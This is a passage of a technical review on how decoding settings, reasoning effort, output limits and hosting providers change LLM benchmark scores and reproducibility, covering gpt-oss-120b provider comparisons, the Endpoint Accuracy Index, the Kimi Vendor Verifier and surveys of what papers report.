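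This evidence is limited because it comes from a single group's experiment with short replies and no reasoning. The experiment compares only greedy decoding with T = 2.0, which few people use. The JailbreakBench column is based on 100 requests per model, so a single request changes the greedy decoding score by a full percentage point.

### Reasoning effort

There is even less evidence on reasoning effort. Howard and colleagues turned reasoning off in the models that offer it, and the Llama 2 models that Chouldechova and colleagues tested do not have the setting. Dimino and colleagues included a reasoning model, Olmo-3-32B-Think, but varied only its temperature. None of these experiments shows whether a model refuses more often at high effort than at low.

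Dimino and colleagues also let their judges read the model's reasoning along with its final reply. A model that works out harmful details in its reasoning and then refuses can therefore count as a success for the attacker. Judges who saw only the final reply would record a refusal. Many commercial services hide the reasoning, so the two kinds of test are hard to compare.

Effort matters most for the newest commercial models. Models such as Claude Sonnet 5 no longer accept a temperature, so experiments like those above cannot be repeated on them, and effort is the main setting left to vary. Effort also interacts with the output limit. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 20 percent of harmful requests at every effort level, but at high effort the limit cuts off 15 percent of its replies, harmful or not, before an answer appears. The reported attack success rate falls to 17 percent, and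 the model seems safer although its tendency to comply has not changed.

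## What comparisons of live providers show

Researchers who run a model on their own machines can change one setting and keep everything else the same, while commercial providers differ in engine, hardware, compression, length limits and defaults all at once. Sending the same questions to several providers shows how far apart their scores are, but researchers need extra evidence to find out how much of the gap comes from settings.

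### gpt-oss-120b and the Azure fix

OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and by mid-month many companies were selling access to it. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models and the services that host them, tested the model on eleven providers, running each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 32 times per provider at high reasoning effort. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) republished the results. Six providers had a median score of 93.3 percent, or 28 problems out of 30. Parasail's median was 90.0 percent, Groq's 86.7, Amazon's 83.3 and Azure's 80.0. CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, came last with 36.7.

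In a typical run, then, Microsoft's Azure solved four fewer problems than the leaders, a gap of 13.3 points. Chance can't explain a gap that wide, because at 80 percent accuracy the standard error is at most 7 points for one run of 30 problems and about 1.6 points for the median of 32 runs.

Lucas Pickup, an engineer at Microsoft, explained that Azure was running old versions of vLLM that ignored the effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort even if the user had asked for high. Microsoft fixed this on all the machines that served the model. By August 20, Artificial Analysis had updated its chart to show a median of 93.3 percent for Azure.

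This before-and-after case is stronger evidence than the ranking. Azure and Cerebras, one of the leaders, differ in hardware, engine and probably much else, and any of those differences could lower the score by a few problems. Comparing Azure with itself a few days later removes most of them. Pickup had also named a specific fault, and once Microsoft corrected it, Azure's score rose to the leaders' level, leaving no gap for another cause to explain. The size of the change is also plausible, since GPT-5.6 Luna scored 9 points higher on AIME 2026 at high effort than at medium in tests by Sun and colleagues.

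Newer versions of vLLM differ from older ones in more than how they handle effort, so another fix in the same update could have contributed to the gap. One way to check is to run gpt-oss-120b at medium effort on a provider that applies the setting. If effort explains the whole gap, the median there should be close to 80 percent.

Groq's median also rose to 93.3 percent in those few days, but without a published cause, the rise shows only that the provider had repaired something. Amazon's median fell from 83.3 to 80.0 percent, a difference of one problem. Google Vertex first appeared on the chart at 83.3 percent.

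Provider rankings also depend on the test. On his blog, Nils Durner collected Artificial Analysis' figures for the same model on Bedrock, Amazon's service for hosted models. A different provider led on each of three benchmarks, and Bedrock trailed the leader by 6.3 points on GPQA-Diamond, 10 on AIME and 4.9 on IFBench, which tests instruction following.

### What went wrong in Epoch AI's comparison

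Epoch AI ran several open models through many providers and recorded the errors. The models included gpt-oss-120b at all three effort levels, two versions of Kimi K2, a large Qwen3 model and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. Epoch AI ran the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond four times on each provider, with the same prompt and scoring. It retried failed requests up to three times and marked the question wrong if every retry failed. OpenRouter paid for the requests sent through its service, but Epoch AI kept editorial control.

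Scores differed between providers for every model, by more for some than for others. At an accuracy of 77 percent, the average of four runs has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so two providers must differ by roughly 4 points before the gap is significant. The errors fall on both sides of the line between settings and other faults:

| What Epoch AI saw | Where | Setting involved |
|---|---|---|
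| Replies cut off by a lower limit than the provider advertised and the request asked for | SiliconFlow, Friendli, Cerebras | Output-token limit |
| A limit too low for the test (excluded from the results) | Novita, SiliconFlow and Cerebras, for gpt-oss-120b | Output-token limit |
| The same performance at low, medium and high effort | gpt-oss on Amazon Bedrock, through OpenRouter | Reasoning effort |
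| Empty or cut-off replies although the limit was not reached | Atlas Cloud, Mancer, Fireworks through OpenRouter | None known |
| Refused requests because of too much traffic | Six providers, mostly for GLM-4.6 through OpenRouter | None |
| No reply within ten minutes | A few requests | The tester's own time limit |
| Endless repetition up to the output limit | Rare | Unclear |

Token limits are the clearest case of a setting that a tester can get wrong without knowing it. Epoch AI found that gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens to answer GPQA-Diamond properly. If a script sets the limit at 100,000 tokens but the provider stops at a lower number, a paper that takes its figure from the script will report the wrong limit, and the score may be too low.

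The Bedrock error resembles Azure's, but it arose at OpenRouter, which did not pass the correct reasoning effort on to Amazon. As a result, the three effort levels gave the same performance, and a researcher using that route could have concluded that gpt-oss-120b doesn't benefit from more reasoning. Comparing the number of reasoning tokens a model uses at its lowest and highest levels would reveal the fault, even on a test too easy to separate the levels by score.

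Errors unrelated to settings can lower a score as much as a setting can. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of its finished replies right, and missing or unfinished replies count as wrong. If a provider refuses 10 percent of requests because it is too busy, the score is 0.90 × 0.80 = 72 percent. If it answers every request but cuts off 10 percent of the replies at random, the score is also 72 percent. Telling the two cases apart requires the error messages and the recorded reason each reply stopped.

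Epoch AI's provider comparison counts failed requests as wrong answers, which widens the gaps between providers. This rule suits a study of how much trouble providers cause, but for its public benchmark results Epoch AI normally repeats requests until no errors remain. The comparison shows that output limits and effort settings cause some of the differences, but it doesn't measure how much each source of error contributes.

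Providers were noticeably worse at serving the newer GLM-4.6 than established models such as Qwen3. gpt-oss-120b had similar problems, and its providers were still fixing their services two weeks after its release. The first scores that outside testers publish for a new open model are therefore the most likely to be affected by these faults.

A model's score can also depend on which of a provider's interfaces is used. Epoch AI quotes a report from the Chinese developer MiniMax that a model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one modelled on OpenAI's. Tau-bench tests how well a model handles customer-service requests with tools.

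### Measuring providers against a reference copy

A ranking of providers compares each one with the best of the others, which may have faults of its own. The Endpoint Accuracy Index, introduced in August 2026, instead compares each provider with a copy of the model that Artificial Analysis (2026) runs on its own machines. The company uses the official weights and the developer's recommended settings, and it publishes the commands it used. It gives each provider the same questions as its own copy and reports the provider's score as a percentage of the copy's score.

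The index combines three tests with equal weight. One has 500 tasks in which the model must call tools correctly, one has 250 hard questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and one has 25 questions about long documents. If a provider's accuracy on each test is a and the reference's is r, the index is:

index = (a_tools / r_tools + a_exam / r_exam + a_documents / r_documents) / 3

According to Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.0 Methodology*, every provider is tested at the temperature the developer recommends, or at 0.6 for reasoning models without a recommendation. Artificial Analysis also uses each provider's highest reasoning mode and longest permitted reply. This removes many of the differences that users encounter, because a provider's default temperature has no effect when the request specifies one. The remaining differences come from compression, software faults, and settings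 that a provider imposes or ignores. Users who don't specify settings could see larger gaps between providers than the index shows.

Even so, output limits made a large difference. For GLM-5.2, the providers with the tightest limits scored at most half as high as the reference on Humanity's Last Exam, because replies ended before the model had finished reasoning. For gpt-oss-120b, some providers' replies contained far fewer reasoning tokens than the reference's at the same requested effort, much as they would have on Azure before the fix. On both models, the lowest-scoring services produced only about half as many output tokens as the reference. A short limit or reduced effort would directly shorten replies, whereas compressing the weights would not.

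Tool use accounts for other gaps. On the tool-calling test with gpt-oss-120b, some providers scored 22 percent and the reference 37 percent. Artificial Analysis attributes such differences to the way providers read and format the model's tool calls, which is not a sampling setting. If such a provider matched the reference on the other two tests, its index would be:

(22/37 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.86, or 86 percent

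If a short output limit halved a provider's score on the hard questions and did no other harm, the provider's index would be 83 percent. Another provider could have nearly the same index for an unrelated reason, so the index has to be read together with its three parts.

In Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 (Max) APIプロバイダーのベンチマークと分析* ("API Provider Benchmarking and Analysis"), nine of the eleven scored providers of GLM-5.2 got between 93 and 100 percent, while Scaleway got 75 and DeepInfra 73. The page lists both DeepInfra's and Nebius's versions as having weights compressed to four bits, and Nebius got 100 percent, so four-bit compression doesn't have to lower the score. It could still have lowered DeepInfra's, because two companies can compress the same model in different ways.

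DeepSeek V4 Pro varied less. Most of its providers were statistically indistinguishable from the reference, and DeepSeek's own service scored slightly above it.

### How the picture changed for gpt-oss-120b

The index also covers gpt-oss-120b. The next table compares the medians from August 2025 with the index scores. The version 1.0 scores come from Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* and the version 1.1 scores from its *gpt-oss-120b (high) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*. The AIME columns give the percentage of problems solved, while the index columns give a percentage of the reference, so a row shows how a provider's position changed, not how its accuracy changed.

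| Provider | AIME median, August 15, 2025 | AIME median, August 20, 2025 | Index, version 1.0 | Index, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | 83.3 | 80.0 | 101 | 104 |
| Azure | 80.0 | 93.3 | 93 | 97 |
| Cerebras | 93.3 | 93.3 | 87 | 92 |
| DeepInfra | 93.3 | 93.3 | 97 | 98 |
| Google Vertex | – | 83.3 | 72 | 78 |
| Groq | 86.7 | 93.3 | 86 | 90 |
| Nebius (Base) | 93.3 | 93.3 | 97 | 102 |
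| Novita | 93.3 | 93.3 | 91 | 93 |
| Parasail | 90.0 | 90.0 | 98 | 97 |
| Together AI | 93.3 | 93.3 | – | 81 |

Amazon went from the bottom of the August 2025 chart to the top of the index. Together AI was among the leaders on AIME but has the second-lowest score in version 1.1 of the index. Some of these shifts come from the change of test, since AIME doesn't involve tools or long documents. A provider with perfect arithmetic but faulty tool calls would do well on AIME and badly on the index.

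Of the twelve providers scored in both versions of the index, eleven scored higher in version 1.1, by up to 6 points. Such a widespread rise suggests that part of it comes from the measurement rather than from improvements by each provider. Version 1.1 narrowed the uncertainty of the long-document test. A small change in score between versions is therefore poor evidence that a particular provider has improved.

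Google Vertex is low in every column where it appears, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. Without a repair or a diagnosis like Pickup's, though, it is unclear whether a setting is responsible.

### Asking the same question a hundred times

All of these comparisons average over many questions. *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs* (Higton, Tucker and Barrie, 2026) instead examined whether a provider gives the same answer to the same question. It used a common social science task, classifying the ideology of sentences from British party manifestos. Common advice for researchers who want repeatable labels is to use an open-weight model at temperature 0.

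Higton and colleagues followed that advice. They had eight models classify each sentence 100 times through OpenRouter, using 33 providers, and ran five model configurations on their own hardware for comparison. The experiment produced about one million classifications. Depending on the model, between 26 and 92 percent of the sentences received the same label every time. On their own hardware, the labels at temperature 0 never changed.

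Requiring 100 identical labels is strict. If each reply had a 0.1 percent chance of a different label, 90 percent of the sentences would still pass, but at 1.3 percent only 27 percent would. A model at the bottom of the range could therefore give its usual label nearly every time. However, 1.3 percent is close to the lowest average rate of change that could produce that result. The changes probably cluster on ambiguous sentences, which would make the average higher.

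The percentages are also a poor guide to benchmark scores, because accuracy stays the same if as many labels change from wrong to right as from right to wrong. These changes do more harm when a researcher publishes the labels themselves, or runs the classification once and uses the result as data.

A router can send successive requests to companies with different defaults. Higton and colleagues found that this explained only part of the variation. For five of the eight models, most of the variation occurred among replies from the same provider.

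That finding is easy to overread. Suppose two providers each answer half of the requests about a sentence, and provider A calls it left-wing 90 percent of the time and provider B 60 percent. Overall, 75 percent of the labels are left-wing. With left-wing counted as 1 and any other label as 0, the usual way of splitting the variance gives:

total: 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

within providers: (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.60 × 0.40) / 2 = 0.165

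between providers: 0.15² = 0.0225

Here, 88 percent of the variance is within providers, although the providers' rates differ by 30 points. The choice of provider can therefore have a large effect even when most of the variance is within providers.

Variation within a provider does not rule out settings as a cause either. Rounding could also produce this variation without any change in settings. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* links differences in rounding to the number of requests that an engine processes together. A commercial service groups requests from many customers, so the group changes from moment to moment. On a researcher's own machine, the group can stay fixed, which fits the perfect repeatability that Higton and colleagues saw there.

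A provider that ignores temperature 0 and samples at a higher value would produce different labels from one request to the next, which would count as variation within the provider. Running two software versions at once, as Azure may have done while Microsoft was updating its machines, would have the same effect. One way to tell these causes apart is to repeat the experiment at temperature 1. If the labels vary as much at 0 as at 1, the provider is probably ignoring the setting.

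Variation between providers can come from penalties, the effort level, the prompt format or compression, but not from top-p or top-k if every provider applies temperature 0.

Routers add a further difficulty because they choose providers for reasons other than accuracy. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) used records from the monitoring service AI Ping to study hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. They estimated that routing could have cut the cost of Qwen3-32B by 37.8 percent compared with buying directly from the developer's official service. They did not test whether the replies were equally good, and they warn against assuming so.

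Li and colleagues found that providers differ in how much text they accept and in how they handle the same type of request. A service that claims to support a standard interface can still lack one of its parameters or return an error without an explanation. A router that switches to such a provider to save money can change the settings in effect without any change to the researcher's script.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

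Moonshot AI has built a test for the companies that host its Kimi models. Kimi published it as the Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside K2.6. It has six parts, and a provider must pass every check in the first before the benchmarks begin:

1. Pre-verification checks that the provider enforces the required temperature, top-p and other settings.
2. OCRBench, a test of reading text in images, takes about five minutes and shows whether image input works at all.
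3. MMMU Pro tests the processing of more varied images.
4. AIME 2025 makes the model write long replies, which can expose compression damage and faults in the engine's stored calculations that short tests miss.
5. A tool-call test measures whether the model calls tools in the same situations as on Moonshot's own service, and whether the calls have the correct format.
6. SWE-Bench has the model repair real software. Moonshot has not released this part, because it depends on a closed test environment.

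The whole procedure took about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each.

*Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, a documentation page for the evaluation tool EvalScope, describes the tool's version of pre-verification. The test covers five settings that Kimi K2 models are supposed to keep fixed: temperature, top-p, the presence penalty, the frequency penalty and the number of replies per request. For each setting, it sends the message "Say 'OK' and nothing else" twice, adding only that setting, first with the required value and then with a wrong one. The provider should answer the first request and reject the second with a 400 error. An eleventh request contains none of the five settings and should also succeed.

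For a model that can think or answer directly, the test runs all eleven messages in both modes. A provider that deploys the model correctly should reject every wrong value and accept every required one. The rejection rate excludes timeouts and other failures, so a provider that rejects three wrong values, accepts one and times out on the fifth has a rejection rate of three out of four.

If Azure's old software had returned an error instead of ignoring the effort setting, users would have noticed the problem on their first request. Through the verifier, Moonshot asks other companies to lock the five settings, as it does on its own service.

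The five settings in the check don't include top-k, min-p, the repetition penalty, the output limit or the reasoning effort, so a provider could pass with a repetition penalty of 1.1. For the message without settings, the check confirms only that the provider answers, so a provider that fills in a temperature of 0.7 could also pass. The AIME test might catch both errors and should expose a short output limit, but a low score wouldn't identify the cause.

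Failing the check doesn't prove that the replies are bad, either. A company might accept a temperature of 0.6 because its customers want the choice, and still run the model correctly at 1.0.

The tool-call part measures agreement with Moonshot's own service, the reference, because it has no independent standard of correctness. Its F1 score combines the share of the provider's tool calls that the reference also made with the share of the reference's calls that the provider also made. If the reference calls a tool on 100 requests and the provider on 90, with 80 in common, the shares are 80/90 and 80/100, and F1 is 2 × 80 / (90 + 100) = 0.84. An F1 of 1.0 is not a realistic target because Kimi K2 Thinking runs at temperature 1.0, so even two runs of Moonshot's own service would not match perfectly.

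### Moonshot's claim about misused settings

Moonshot says it built the verifier because of its experience with K2 Thinking. After the release, users often reported unusual benchmark scores, and Moonshot says it traced a "significant portion" of these cases to misused decoding parameters. This is the most direct claim by a developer that wrong settings caused an open model's disputed scores. Moonshot doesn't say how many cases it examined, how many points the errors took off the scores, or how it ruled out other causes. A "significant portion" could mean a fifth of the cases or most of them.

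Moonshot also describes a problem beyond the settings. On one benchmark, its own service and another company's produced very different results, and further tests convinced it that such differences are widespread. The later parts of the verifier test mainly for engineering faults, which suggests that Moonshot doesn't expect correct settings to remove the gaps.

Moonshot has a commercial interest in the result because it competes with the companies it tests to sell access to Kimi models. It also chose the tests and uses its own service as the standard for the tool-call comparison. The newsletter for an earlier version, Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"*, promotes the official service by citing an evaluation by Andon Labs as confirmation that it gives a major improvement in tool calls. Blaming other companies' settings for a poor score also protects the model's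 reputation. However, Moonshot has published most of the test code, so a provider that disputes a result can run the same tests.

Independent figures for Kimi K3, a newer model, give little reason to prefer Moonshot's own service on accuracy. In Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (Max) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, eleven providers have index scores between 95 and 101 percent of the reference, a far narrower range than the 78 to 104 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot's service has 100 percent, the same as Modal and Nebius and one point below Parasail and Together AI.

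The verifier may have helped to narrow it, since Moonshot says it gives hosting companies early access to new models so they can test their systems. But the index supplies the temperature itself, and providers may have learned to serve open models better in the year between the two releases. A direct test would follow the Azure case and compare the same provider's scores shortly before and after it began to enforce the settings.

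## What papers and evaluation software report

Testers who compare providers know which settings they requested, but readers of a paper can learn the settings only from its text and any published code. Several surveys have counted how often papers and code disclose their settings, but each survey covers only some settings.

### Engines and environment files

The largest survey is in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, which also compared inference engines. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr collected more than 35,000 papers accepted between 2023 and 2025 at five leading conferences on machine learning and language processing to find out how often researchers who run open models name the engine.

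A keyword search first removed papers that never mention language models. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, then processed the full text of the rest to find those in which the researchers had run an open-weight text model themselves, which left 9,018 papers. The same model searched these for the name of an engine and a link to the code. If the link led to GitHub, a program looked for files that describe the software environment, such as a list of required packages.

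| What the paper offers | Papers | Share of 9,018 |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub with an environment file | 3,860 | 43% |
| Code on GitHub without one | 1,778 | 20% |
| GitHub link to a deleted or empty repository | 460 | 5% |
| Link to another site, contents not checked | 663 | 7% |
| No code | 2,257 | 25% |

Of the 2,257 papers without code, 820 (36 percent) named the engine, most often Hugging Face's Transformers or vLLM. Of the 460 with a deleted or empty repository, 180 named it. The remaining 1,717 papers, 19 percent of the total, have neither the engine's name nor any available code.

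Pape and colleagues checked 50 papers by hand at each stage. They agreed with the model on relevance for 44 papers, on code links for 48 and on engines for 47. In most of the engine errors, the model had mistaken a low-level software library for an engine, so the 36 percent figure is probably slightly too high. They also instructed the model to reject any paper too vague to classify, which probably removed some of the worst-documented work.

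The survey counted engines and environment files but did not count temperatures. An engine's version can help a reader work out a missing temperature, because vLLM's defaults changed with version 0.8.0. If the environment file lists vLLM without a version, a new installation normally gets the latest release, so someone repeating a 2024 test could run it at a different temperature without warning.

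### How often papers state a temperature

Two studies checked which settings software-engineering papers report. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (Korn, Metzger and colleagues, 2026) covers 286 papers from three leading conferences between 2022 and 2025. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) covers 85 papers from two of those conferences in 2024. The table shows how many papers reported each detail. A dash means that the study gives no count.

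| Detail | Korn and colleagues, 286 papers | Angermeir and colleagues, 85 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the model | 92% | 91% |
| Exact version of the model | 16% | – |
| Temperature | 46% (131) | 34% (29) |
| Output-token limit | 12% (33) | – |
| Top-p | 10% (29) | 16% (14), including other settings such as top-k |

At most 29 of the 286 papers reported all three of temperature, top-p and the output limit. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because a paper that used temperature 0 doesn't need to report top-p. But the output limit matters at every temperature, and only about one paper in nine reported it.

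Reporting habits differ between fields. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that applies psychological tests to language models, concludes that most studies in that field report their inference settings, but it gives no count. *A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories* (2025) found that some studies give details, while others leave the settings undefined or at their defaults.

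Reviewers may contribute to the gaps. Korn and colleagues surveyed people who had reviewed for the three conferences and analysed 89 responses, 82 percent of which called the exact model version essential. The questionnaire covered eleven reporting practices, none about sampling settings, though five respondents brought up temperature and top-p on their own. The resulting guideline is based on the same eleven practices, so it covers model versions and prompts but has no rule on temperature.

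Korn and colleagues suggest that page limits lead researchers to cut details. That may explain a missing prompt, which can fill a page, but it is a weaker explanation for a missing temperature, which takes only a few words to report.

A reported temperature can also differ from the one the model used. Korn and colleagues used three language models, including DeepSeek-V3-0324, to select papers for their review, and state that they ran all three at a temperature of 1.0 through the models' "respective APIs". If they used DeepSeek's own API for DeepSeek-V3-0324, the conversion described earlier changed the requested 1.0 to 0.3.

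### What happened when researchers repeated the experiments

Angermeir and colleagues also tried to repeat the published experiments. Of the 85 papers, 69 used OpenAI models, and 18 of those came with code and data that seemed complete. The researchers could run only five of the 18, and repeated each up to 30 times or until the cost reached about $500. They reproduced two in part and none in full.

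The largest failure was on a test of translating programs from one language to another. The original paper reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9 percent of Python programs correctly. In 15 new runs, 95 percent of the results fell between 45.6 and 55.3 percent. The original paper did not specify which version of GPT-4 it used, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. A different version, a different setting or a change in the surrounding code could explain the gap, but the missing details make it impossible to tell.

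In another experiment, on finding security flaws in code, one configuration's precision (the share of reported flaws that were real) ranged from 50 to 82 percent across 30 runs. The original paper's 75.2 percent falls within that range, but so would almost any other plausible value. A published score from a noisy test is hard to confirm or refute unless the paper reports how much the score varied between runs.

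Code can fill some gaps that papers leave. Of the 18 sets of code that seemed complete, 15 set the temperature, while only 29 of the 85 papers stated it. These 18 come from the best-documented papers in the group, so the comparison overstates how often code in general specifies the temperature. Ten of the 18 still didn't specify the exact model version.

### Code that leaves the choice to the provider

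Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, searched 692 open-source projects that call language models. These are mostly working software, not research code, but they show how often programmers leave settings out. A detector looked through the Python files for calls with missing settings:

- In 43.9 percent of projects, at least one call left the temperature unset.
- In 42.1 percent, at least one call had no visible bound on its use of resources, such as an output-token limit, a time limit or a maximum number of retries.
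- In 0.9 percent, or six projects, at least one call to a reasoning model left the effort unset.

The detector examines one file at a time, so it raises a false alarm when another file supplies the setting. In a hand-checked sample, about 79 percent of its temperature warnings and 78 percent of its limit warnings were correct. It missed more calls than it wrongly flagged, with 15 missed calls and 9 false alarms for temperature, and 14 missed calls and 5 false alarms for limits. The true number of calls without these settings is therefore probably higher than the detector reported.

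The figure for reasoning effort is weak evidence of how often programmers choose a level, because the detector has to recognise that a call goes to a reasoning model, and many of the projects may not use one.

Chenail-Larcher and colleagues advise programmers to set the temperature, the limits and the reasoning effort explicitly, because defaults differ between providers and change over time. But if a program sets top-p or top-k, they recommend leaving temperature out, since several controls on randomness are hard to tune together. The engine then falls back on a default temperature, which works against the aim of setting values explicitly. The advice would also rule out Qwen's recommended settings for Qwen3, which combine temperature, top-p and top-k. For a published test, setting all three is safer wherever the provider allows it.

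### Four defaults for one benchmark

Most evaluators don't write their own test program. They use an evaluation harness, software that sends benchmark questions to a model and scores the replies, and a harness has defaults too. Epoch AI compared four programs that run GPQA-Diamond:

| Program | Default temperature | System message |
|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness, from the research group EleutherAI | 0.0 for models reached through an API | None |
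| simple-evals, from OpenAI | 0.5 | Depends on the model; none for reasoning models |
| openbench, from Groq | 0.5 | A one-sentence instruction to be helpful |
| gpt-oss, from OpenAI | 1.0 when started from the command line | None |

OpenAI appears twice, with a different default each time. The programs also word the question differently. These values describe the code as of January 2026 or earlier, and the maintainers may have changed them since. Anyone checking a score needs the default from the version that produced it.

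The provider's rules come on top of the harness's default. The next table shows what the three defaults would lead to if the harness sent them to three of the services described earlier:

| Temperature sent | DeepSeek-V3-0324, DeepSeek's API | Kimi K2.6 with thinking, Kimi's API | Claude Sonnet 5 through OpenRouter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | Runs at 0.0 | Error | Setting dropped |
| 0.5 | Runs at 0.15 | Error | Setting dropped |
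| 1.0 | Runs at 0.3 | Runs at 1.0 | Setting dropped |

A paper that says it ran all three models "with the harness's default temperature" could therefore be describing three different situations.

On GPQA-Diamond, the effect on scores seems small. Epoch AI reports that developers' published scores match those of independent testers, and it found no significant difference when it ran gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures. Other models are more sensitive to temperature, as La Rosa's tests of Llama-3.1-8B showed.

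Tests of agents also depend on the defaults of the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task step by step. Each scaffold comes with its own prompts and sampling settings. According to Epoch AI, changing the scaffold moved scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percent for GPT-5 and up to 15 percent for Kimi K2 Thinking. These figures reflect more than sampling, because the tools and prompts changed too.

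*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) found that some papers on agents state "greedy decoding" but omit the engine and the token limit for each task. The audit calls this decoding underspecification and often found it in papers that introduce a new scaffold. It covers only twelve papers and concedes that a reasonable auditor might accept "greedy decoding" as enough. However, Ollama's repetition penalty has an effect even under greedy decoding, which is a good reason to require more detail.

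### Comparing open and closed models

Papers that test many models must decide whether to use the same settings for all of them. A sensible rule is to follow each developer's recommendation. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026), which tests whether models can produce random samples from a given distribution, ran the Qwen3 models at Qwen's recommended values. It then varied temperature (from 0 to 10), top-p and top-k one at a time. The models failed at every value tested, so the paper's conclusion doesn't depend on these settings.

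Closed models often come without a recommended temperature, so researchers may use 0 instead. In the survey for *A Methodological Framework for LLM-Based Mining of Software Repositories*, most respondents who configured their models chose a low or zero temperature to get repeatable outputs. A paper could therefore run open models at their recommended settings and closed models at temperature 0.

Testing a closed reasoning model at a temperature near zero and open models at their recommended temperature would distort the comparison. The closed model might loop, while the recommended temperature protects the open models from looping. The closed model's replies would also be nearly identical across runs, so its score would look more certain than that of an open model whose replies vary. Both scores would still depend on which questions the benchmark contains.

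The effect could be much larger with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, because testers can set the temperature to 0 only if they turn reasoning off. In Sun and colleagues' tests, turning reasoning on usually raised scores more than any further increase in reasoning effort.

Other evaluations leave closed models at their defaults, as Duan and colleagues did in their 2026 study of looping. This is a fair way to measure what an ordinary customer gets, but a poor way to compare what the models can do, because default reasoning effort differs between companies. Sun and colleagues' results showed that the level of reasoning effort can change which of two models scores higher.

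Defaults also matter for the models that do the scoring. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared seventeen models, including gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek V4 Pro, as judges of other models' replies. If a study of this kind left reasoning effort unset, gpt-oss-120b would run at medium effort and DeepSeek V4 Pro at high. The paper describes its inference settings in an appendix, where readers often have to look for them.

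### What to report

Pape and colleagues recommend different details depending on how much of the system the researcher controls. Combined with the advice from Chenail-Larcher and colleagues on limits and reasoning effort, and the gaps found by *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, their recommendations give this minimal list:

1. The exact version of the model and, for open weights, the number format or compression.
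2. Where the model ran. For a researcher's own machine, this means the engine, its version and the hardware. For a hosted model, it means the provider and the dates of the test. For a router, it also means the routing rules, the provider that answered each request, and whether failed requests went to another provider.
3. Every sampling setting, including the penalties and any setting left at its default.
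4. The output-token limit, the time limit and the number of retries.
5. The reasoning effort, or whether thinking was on.
6. The full prompt, including the system message and the chat template, which arranges the messages into the format the model expects.
7. The number of runs, how they were combined, and the result for each question.

If a language model scores the replies, the same details need to be reported for that model, along with the scoring scale. When Kim and colleagues asked GPT-5-mini to grade the same replies on a scale from 0.74 to 1.48 instead of 0 to 5, the average score on one benchmark, converted to a common scale, fell from 97.4 to 89.9.

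Most of the list fits in one sentence, as in this made-up example for an open model: "Qwen3-8B, 16-bit weights, vLLM 0.11.0 on one H100, thinking on, temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95, top-k 20, min-p and penalties off, 32,768 output tokens, mean of five runs."

A report of a closed model's score should list the settings the provider doesn't accept, as in "Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic's API, 1 to 3 October 2026, adaptive thinking at high effort, 64,000 output tokens, no sampling settings accepted, mean of five runs." Anthropic could still change something behind the API later. When researchers can't fix a hosted model's version or the route to it, Pape and colleagues advise describing the result as time-dependent.
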